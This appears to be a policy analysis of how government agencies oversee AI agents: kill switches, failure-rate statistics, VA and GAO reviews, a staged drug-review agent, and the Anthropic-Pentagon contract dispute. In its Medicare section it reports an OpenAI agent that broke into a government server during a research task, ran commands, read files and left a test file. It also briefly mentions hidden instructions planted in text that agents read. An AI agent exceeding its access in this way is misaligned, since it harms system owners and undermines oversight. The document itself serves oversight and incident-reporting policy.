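An agency can also use the register to find and retire unused agents. An agent that nobody has opened since a training class may still have access to a folder, and its maker may have left. The agency could suspend any agent after 60 days without a session and revoke its permissions 30 days later. This rule would suspend the analyst's agent between uses, which are about 90 days apart, so owners should be able to restore a suspended agent with a click. The agency should keep a retired agent's instructions and logs in case of a later complaint.

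Sometimes an agency has to stop an agent at once. Fernandez said that the employees responsible for an agent "need to have a kill switch". A button that only ends the conversation isn't enough, because the agent may have scheduled runs, messages waiting to go out, or other agents working under it that still hold valid credentials. If one of those changes a record every two seconds on a ten-minute token, it can make 300 more changes after someone presses the button. A proper stop control would do the following:

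1. Suspend the agent's identity, so that the authorization server issues no new tokens.
2. Revoke the tokens it already has, along with those of any agents under it.
3. Cancel queued tool calls and scheduled runs.
4. End the running processes.
5. Preserve the log and list the changes that staff may need to reverse.

Revoking an agent's access token often fails to cut off its access immediately. Some file stores check only whether a token has expired, so they accept a revoked token until its expiry time. The agency can test for this by stopping a harmless agent mid-task and checking which requests still succeed.

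Public documents show parts of these controls. The Army's requirements for Project Griffin include a kill switch, an undo function and a service ticket for every action, though a requirement isn't evidence that the control works. Officials have released counts of GenAI.mil's agents and sessions, so somebody is recording when staff create and use agents, but the counts don't show whether the platform also records owners, permissions and approvals. The FDA has promised that staff validate outputs, but that doesn't show whether the agency could reconstruct a particular tool call.

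Civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, which are the closest thing to a public register. GAO used them for its April review of AI purchases, but had to ask officials whether the entries it selected involved contracts. The Pentagon's list of more than 200 AI activities is classified. An inventory is also too coarse for monitoring agents, since one entry could cover a platform with 100,000 of them.

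### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers run an agent *n* times and it never fails. If each run independently has the same probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. At any higher rate, the testers would see at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

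The limit falls slowly compared with the number of sessions on GenAI.mil, which was about 180,000 a week in April.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a week this allows at 180,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,800 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 180 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 18 |
| 540,000 | 1 in 180,000 | 1 |

If a check of 3,000 sessions finds no failures, the upper limit on failures is still 180 a week, though the true number could be zero. Lowering that limit to one a week would require checking every session on the platform for three weeks and finding no failures. A single failure in the 3,000 sessions would raise the limit to about 4.7/*n* per session, where *n* is the number of sessions checked, or roughly 285 failures a week.

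The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that they resemble real use. Running an agent 3,000 times on the same three tidy folders is closer to repeating one test 3,000 times. It would show how consistent the agent is, but not what it does with an empty folder. A random sample of real sessions is better evidence. At five minutes each, checking 300 sessions a week takes 25 hours, and ten weeks without a failure would add up to 3,000 runs. If the supplier replaced the model in week six, the count would have to start again.

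It also assumes that whoever checks the runs notices every failure. If they notice only half, a clean record of 3,000 runs gives a limit of about 6/*n*, or 360 failures a week. The radiologists' results suggest that missing half is quite possible.

An agent's risk of failure also grows with the number of steps in a task. If a report takes 20 steps, each step works 99% of the time and a single failed step spoils the report, the chance of a good report is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. An office that produces 200 such reports a week would have about 36 bad ones. For 99% of its reports to be good, each step would have to work about 99.95% of the time.

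This calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but the assumption matters less here. The share of good reports could range from 80%, if no two failures fell on the same report, to 99%, if all the failures fell on the same reports. The 82% is near the bottom of that range, so the true figure could be much higher. If the agent also noticed and corrected half of its failed steps before going on, about 90% of the reports would be good.

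An agency should count serious failures separately from minor ones. Because serious failures are rare, it will need many more runs to usefully estimate how often they happen.

### The Veterans Affairs review of clinical chat tools

A count of zero failures also means little if staff had no way to report one. The best official evidence on this comes from the Office of Inspector General (OIG), an independent watchdog inside the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the military. Its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined how clinical staff use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The review covers chat, not agents, so it contains no evidence about tool calls or automatic actions. But the department had given staff general-purpose tools and left them to find uses, much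 as the Pentagon did with Agent Designer.

The inspectors worked from October 2025 to February 2026, with a break of more than three weeks for a government shutdown. They read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders of the health service and the technology office. They also used Copilot Chat to review their evidence, then checked its output against the originals.

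VA cannot measure how widely staff use the chat tools for clinical work. The inspectors instead reviewed an app where staff shared prompts, and classed 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarizing patients' care. Staff who share prompts are probably keener on the tools than most, so these proportions may not hold for all staff. No central office chose or tested the prompts.

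The inspectors didn't measure the tools' error rate. They cited an outside study of AI-written clinical notes, in which the notes left out 3.5% of sentences with relevant clinical information. About 17% of those omissions could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment, or about six serious omissions per thousand relevant sentences. If a visit produced 50 relevant sentences and omissions were independent, about one note in four would have at least one serious omission.

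VA could have applied stricter existing rules to the chat tools. A 2025 White House budget office memo requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on health. VA put Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, in this category, so it had to test the tool before use, monitor it and provide human oversight. It didn't put the chat tools in this category, although staff were using them to draft the same kind of note.

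VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. VA OIG called the analogy flawed, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chat tool writes something new. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The same budget office memo partly supports this approach, since it tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements. But it also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk, and a busy doctor can't test a prompt for its error rate.

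The inspectors searched the system in which staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This does not show that AI caused no errors, because the form had no category for AI. A patient safety manager might file a report according to what happened to the patient, without recording that a chat tool had written the note. VA also had no way to identify records written with AI, so nobody could check them for errors afterward.

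In 2025 the department's patient safety center asked for AI to be an option on the form, but the military health agency that shares the system gave no formal decision. The people introducing the chat tools hadn't coordinated with the center. Its AI lead reported only one meeting on the subject with the health service's digital office.

VA OIG thought the problem serious enough to publish a warning in January, before its inspectors had finished their work. It said the health service had no formal process to report, track and respond to safety problems with generative AI. The patient safety center has since gained a seat on a committee that assesses AI and plans to add an AI category to the reporting form.

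The June report made three recommendations to the under secretary for health:

- define which clinical uses of the chat tools are permissible, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks
- evaluate whether to adapt the safeguards for tools such as Ambient AI Scribe to the chat tools
- build AI risks into existing patient safety programs, and train staff to report problems

The under secretary agreed "in principle" with the first recommendation and fully with the other two. His plan includes tests before deployment, continued monitoring and penalties for inappropriate use. He set a target of April 2027 for all three recommendations, fifteen months after the January warning, and the tools are changing in the meantime. Neither tool could search the web when the inspectors studied them, but the health service has since reported that Copilot Chat can. It may therefore now read text from outsiders,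 which could contain hidden instructions.

### Two GAO reviews

GAO published reviews of AI in April and October. Neither covered agents that staff build or use for office work, but both are relevant to whether agencies keep track of AI once they have it.

The first, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, VA and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. None of the four, including GSA, had a policy that required it to record what it had learned, so none did so systematically. The White House budget office wanted agencies to share such lessons through an online collection run by GSA. GAO recommended that each agency adopt such a policy, and all four agreed. The 13 purchases weren't a representative sample, so they don't show how common each problem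 is across government.

Biometric Update gives two examples from the review. VA retired a suicide prevention tool in January 2023 after deciding it wasn't enough of an improvement to justify its cost, but didn't document the lessons. The Federal Emergency Management Agency told a supplier that the supplier's model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, but didn't document that either. Another office could buy the same tool without learning of the problem. Agents that staff build in three minutes are even easier to duplicate, so an agent register should include why each agent was retired.

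For the October review, GAO surveyed one official from each of ten Pentagon AI projects, out of more than 300. The ten included systems that identify targets and process surveillance. Three officials said they "don't know" whether anyone will continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story published by KJZZ. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which date from a 2021 memo and encourage monitoring.

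An official who doesn't know whether monitoring will happen probably hasn't arranged the people, money and record-keeping system it needs, all of which are easier to arrange before deployment. But an answer of "don't know" doesn't mean there will be no monitoring, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also pointed out that the principles come from a memo and aren't binding instructions.

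GAO recommended that the Pentagon clarify the duties and meeting schedules of its AI oversight office and deal with the staff shortage in its responsible AI division. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the review came out.

In the strategy for its own use of AI, GAO (2026) plans to monitor costs, performance and outcomes for each use, each system and the whole portfolio. An agency with an agent builder needs all three levels of monitoring, because a platform can run perfectly while one badly made agent sends out wrong reports.

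### The Medicare portal and the duty to notify

Even an agency with good monitoring may depend on someone else to tell it what an agent has done. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. No Australian agency had given it to staff, but the case shows how slowly an agency can learn of an agent's actions.

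The agent's task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server without a password. It read some of the site's internal files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government described the effect as minor and asked for the data to be moved from the old portal to a better-protected one.

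OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. Emails that the government released in November make it possible to divide up the delay:

- **55 days until OpenAI had it on record.** The company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. It came across the break-in during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.
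- **29 days until OpenAI told anyone in Australia.** The company said it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and later acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).
- **Nine days until the news reached the top.** OpenAI wrote to a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there checked it once a day, although the agency's security operations center works around the clock. They read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it only after nine days.

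Each delay has a different remedy. A law requiring notice within three days of discovery would have brought the email forward to mid-August, but the government would still have learned of the break-in about eight weeks after it happened. Only better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened the first 55 days. The company evidently had records of what the agent did, since the review found it, but nobody had acted on them at the time. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet improperly, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

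The last nine days were the government's responsibility. OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia didn't contact the company for details until 22 September. An agency that wants quick notice has to give suppliers an address that staff monitor around the clock, and decide beforehand whom those staff should call.

Companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to the Czech magazine Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The article adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report. The Australian police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

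On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. It published the recommendations but not the findings, so outsiders can't check how the reviewers explained the delays. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the review asked the government to consider requiring companies to report incidents, including "misaligned behaviour", within a set time. It also proposed looking at a new offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. As of November, it had not said how long companies would have to report.

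The parliamentary inquiry went into more detail in its final report, which makes 46 recommendations. It recommends clear deadlines for reporting incidents and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies' systems, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). An evaluator with that access might have noticed the break-in before August, whereas a reporting deadline alone couldn't have led to its earlier discovery.

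The inquiry also recommends barring regulators from penalizing a company based on information it was required to report. Regulators could still impose penalties based on their own investigations. A careless company might escape a fine by reporting the problem first, but the alternative is probably worse, because a company that expects a fine has good reason not to search billions of old runs for problems. The rapid review suggested considering similar protection for reports of near misses, which are more common than actual break-ins and so reveal weaknesses sooner.

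A short deadline also has drawbacks, because early reports are often wrong and an agency that receives fifty vague warnings a week may overlook the one that matters. A brief first notice followed by a fuller account would solve most of these problems. OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August which server was vulnerable, and in September explained the agent's behavior.

Britain also lacks mandatory incident reporting, one of the missing safeguards listed in the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee wants this reporting to include near misses, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

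The Australian proposals mainly cover companies that develop AI models. If a public servant's agent emailed a confidential file to a stranger, her agency would have the log, but the supplier might not know it had happened. The agency would then have to decide whether to tell the people named in the file, and it could decide quickly only if the log showed which file the agent had sent.

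## Conditions for moving agents onto sensitive work

The Pentagon and the FDA are extending AI to work in which a mistake could expose a secret, misdirect a strike or put a harmful drug on sale. In Hegseth's January memo on AI strategy, which set the military's direction, the Department of War promised its 3 million personnel leading AI models "at all classification levels". Harper reports that the secret and top secret networks are next.

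| Work | What the AI does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil on classified networks | Probably the same drafting, searching and agent building as on the unclassified network | Not announced |
| Agent Network, for battle management and targeting | Scans intelligence and operational systems and presents options | Whether to strike, and what |
| Classification pilot | Helps to classify information and keeps the record of decisions | Not announced |
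| FDA agents in pre-market review | Assist reviewers with multi-step tasks | Every regulatory decision, and whether to use an agent at all |

### Secrets, targets and new drugs

A classified network keeps most outsiders away from an agent, which makes hidden instructions and leaks to strangers less likely. But people with the same clearance aren't all entitled to the same files, so a shared agent could still show one planner details of another's operation. The January memo also expands the data agents could reach. It lets the Pentagon's AI office direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses the office's request for data has to justify the refusal within seven days.

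The memo describes the Agent Network as covering work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes a narrower role, in which the agents turn findings into options "within seconds" but don't select or strike targets on their own. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners in the project.

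Suppose an agent marks a warehouse as an ammunition store from last week's images, and leaves out a report from this morning that families are sheltering there. The commander still makes the decision, but without the fact that would have changed it. The screen could show the age of each source and list the reports the agent found but didn't use. The department promises "rigorous testing" throughout development, but the announcement contains no results or pass marks.

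On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small pilot deployment, within six months, of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). According to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, his memo calls ACME a suite of "artificial intelligence-aided tools", so it may not be an agent by NIST's test. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the single authoritative reference for the department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have always made.

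"Reference" could mean a database of those officials' decisions, or it could mean that the software decides and the officials sign. Executive Order 13526 gives designated people the power to classify, so a person presumably still has to sign, but someone who signs hundreds of proposed markings a day may not read them.

There is a good case for the pilot. An Air Force notice from August describes outdated documents, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabeling, and that most information isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He also warned that AI could misclassify information faster than people do, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from many declassified fragments. If the software processed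 the whole backlog and marked one page in a thousand too low, about 140,000 pages would be under-classified.

Hogan Lovells' *FDA says Agentic AI is used for premarket reviews, inspections, and more* calls pre-market review "a sensitive and untested frontier" for agents, although the FDA has long used data analysis to pick imports and factories for inspection. The law firm worries that one company's data could affect another's application, and the FDA has limited authority to use data that way. The agency says its models don't train on what companies submit, but the firm asks whether an agent must also "forget" one application before it starts the next. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could carry a rival's unpublished results into a review even if its model was never trained on them.

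The way the Pentagon measures success may make caution harder. Under Hegseth's memo, future funding will depend mainly on measures of usage and mission impact. An office that withdraws a faulty agent for a month of testing will lose usage and get no credit under the memo for the errors it avoided.

### What official rules require first

The strictest American rules come from the White House budget office's memo M-25-21, which the VA inspectors used in their review of chat tools. Before an agency uses high-impact AI, it must test the system under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects. It must also arrange monitoring, operator training, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using systems that didn't. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. Small, short pilots can also be exempt, though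 a tool open to every employee is unlikely to count as small.

The memo exempts national security systems. By law, these include systems used for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces, and systems that hold classified information. They do not include routine administrative systems such as payroll. The exemption therefore covers the Agent Network and a classified GenAI.mil, but the memo may well apply to an agent that writes award packages on the unclassified network.

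| Document | Version | Legal force | Does it bind national security work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House budget office memo M-25-21 | April 2025 | Binding policy for federal agencies | No, it exempts national security systems |
| Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners | 2026 | Advice | No |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | First edition, January 2026 | Voluntary, for any organization | No |
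| UK government's AI Playbook | February 2025 | Guidance for public bodies | No |
| Australia's Policy for the responsible use of AI in government | Version 2.0, December 2025 | Mandatory policy for most national agencies | No, it leaves out defense and the intelligence agencies |

The joint guidance is the most restrictive about which work agents should do. Read literally, its advice to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks rules out everything in the Pentagon's and the FDA's plans. But the guidance is not binding, and the Pentagon is going ahead with its plans.

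Singapore's framework is the most specific about agents. Under it, organizations should limit an agent's tools and autonomy before release, name the people accountable, have someone approve significant actions, and introduce agents gradually. The UK playbook calls for meaningful human control at the right stages but leaves public bodies to decide which stages those are. UK data protection law adds a firmer rule that people can ask for human intervention when software alone makes a significant decision about them. Australia's policy requires agencies to keep a register of AI uses, name an owner for each and assess the impact of those that could materially influence administrative decisions.

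None of these documents sets an acceptable error rate. Perhaps none could, because a rate that is tolerable for a uniform helper would be far too high for a drug review. But without one, each agency chooses its own pass marks, and one that is keen to release a tool can choose easy ones.

Agencies also decide for themselves whether a use is high-impact, as VA did with its chat tools. The FDA would do better to treat any agent that selects evidence for a drug decision as high-impact from the start. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact even when a person oversees it. The FDA could argue that its agents are never the "principal basis" for a decision because reviewers make the decisions, but that argument is weak if reviewers rely on the agents to identify the evidence.

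### A drug-review agent, stage by stage

Suppose a drug regulator wants an agent to read a company's application and compile a table of every patient who may have suffered liver damage, with a link to the page describing each case. The agent doesn't judge whether the drug is safe. The figures in this example are invented.

| Stage | Evidence needed to advance | Event that sends the agent back | Official rule | Inference |
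|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical cases | It finds 98% of known cases, including every fatal one, and opens no other company's file | Any failure keeps it here | M-25-21 requires testing before use | The pass marks and the ban on other companies' files |
| Parallel running | It misses no more cases than reviewers do on live applications | Several misses with the same cause: return to historical cases | M-25-21 requires realistic tests | The comparison with reviewers |
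| Drafts for review | Reviewers catch 18 of 20 omissions planted in the agent's tables | A serious omission that emerges after a decision, or a new model: return to historical cases | M-25-21 requires oversight, training and monitoring | The planted omissions and the return rule |
| Limited action | No further stage | A request about the wrong application: return to drafts | None for these actions; Singapore's voluntary framework advises approval of significant ones | The choice of actions |

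The regulator tests the agent on 50 closed applications in which reviewers had identified 600 liver cases. The agent finds 591 of them (98.5%), including all the deaths. It also lists 14 cases that nobody had recorded, and two specialists confirm nine of these. The team should favor applications whose reviews were never published, because the FDA publishes many of its drug reviews and the model's training data may have included the answers. The test files should also include a few hidden instructions and a folder from a rival company, to check whether the agent follows the instructions or opens the folder.

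**Parallel running.** For the next 30 applications, reviewers work as usual and don't see the agent's tables. Afterwards the team compares the two. Together they have found 200 cases, of which the reviewers missed 12 and the agent missed 8, so 180 cases appear on both lists. If the two miss cases independently, the true total is about

188 × 192 ÷ 180 ≈ 200.5

which suggests that hardly any case escaped both. The assumption is generous, though, because a page that is hard for a person to read is often hard for software too.

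The agent does better than the reviewers overall, but seven of its eight misses came from scanned, handwritten notes at one hospital, and another application might consist largely of such notes. The team therefore sends the agent back to a developer, who has it flag every page it can't read reliably. The team then tests it again on old files with extra scans. In a second parallel run, the agent misses 3 of 190 cases, with no common cause, while the reviewers miss 11.

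**Drafts for review.** Reviewers now start from the agent's table. The team secretly removes 20 real cases from various tables and restores them before anyone makes a decision. The reviewers notice only seven of the missing cases, because they carefully checked the entries in each table but could not find omitted patients that way.

The regulator therefore now has reviewers compare the agent's table with a list of every patient whose blood tests showed liver enzymes above three times the normal limit. An ordinary database query, with no AI, produces the list. In a fresh test, the reviewers catch 18 of 20 omissions, which is just enough.

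A full search used to take reviewers ten hours per application, and checking the agent's table takes four. On one application in five, reviewers still do a full search before they open the table, so that they keep the skill and the regulator can measure what the agent misses. Those applications take 14 hours, so the average is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 14, or six hours. The agent therefore saves an average of four hours per application. A supplier would probably advertise a saving of six hours, which leaves out the full searches.

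**Limited action**

The regulator considers letting the agent act when a page is missing, which could mean opening an internal ticket or writing to the company. Staff can close a mistaken ticket in a moment, but a letter can't be taken back and may reveal what worries the reviewers.

The agent is allowed to compile tables and open internal tickets. A person writes every letter to a company, and the agent makes no recommendation about approval.

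An agent that gathers evidence for disability benefits could go through the same stages, but the agency should also show the claimant the list of records the agent found before anyone decides her claim. She usually knows which doctors she has seen, and she may be the only person who can notice that a record is missing. M-25-21 requires a route of appeal for high-impact uses, but the recommendation to show her the list beforehand is an inference from how such errors arise.

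### The dispute over "any lawful use"

M-25-21 would require none of this for the Agent Network. The limits on the network come from statutes, Pentagon policies and, in some cases, contracts with suppliers. In a January memo, Hegseth set out to remove the contractual limits. He told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days, by 8 July.

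Anthropic was already negotiating over such a clause. According to the undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its usage restrictions during talks in the fall of 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

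The company said it limited Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet carry it out reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. For its limit on surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions and described the exceptions as "high-level usage areas".

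The Pentagon holds that elected officials and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a policy group, Thayer (2026) makes the practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether a vital system will work when commanders need it.

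When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk under the law at issue | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
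| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its public criticism? | Yes | No, it acted over the contract terms |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the appeals court held that training a model not to do certain tasks can count as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. Judge Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

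Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced its decision by 20 November.

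The usage policy was only a contract term. The California court found that Anthropic couldn't enforce it through the software and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so there is little basis for the fear that the company might switch off a deployed system. It is more reasonable to worry about later versions, since a new model can refuse work that the old one did. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals while using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of the government one, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them. If an agent refuses halfway through a task, that could be worse than refusing at the start. The Pentagon can guard against this by testing each new version for refusals and keeping the old one available, whoever the supplier is.

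The department can also test Anthropic's claim about reliability. If Claude, or any other model, can't tell a launcher from a school bus often enough, an "any lawful use" clause won't improve it. The department has to find this out and set its own limit, which it can do as easily with the clause as without it. Surveillance is harder, because better testing wouldn't settle how much the government should be allowed to learn about its citizens. That is a matter for Congress. A contract with one company is a poor substitute for a statute, since the Pentagon can buy from another company.

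Other suppliers have accepted GenAI.mil's terms while describing limits of their own. OpenAI's head of government sales said its deployment pairs powerful tools with "meaningful human judgment" for high-stakes decisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. That principle doesn't establish who decides what counts as meaningful if the company and the Pentagon disagree. Even a complete court victory for Anthropic wouldn't put its two limits back into a contract, because the California judge agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers.
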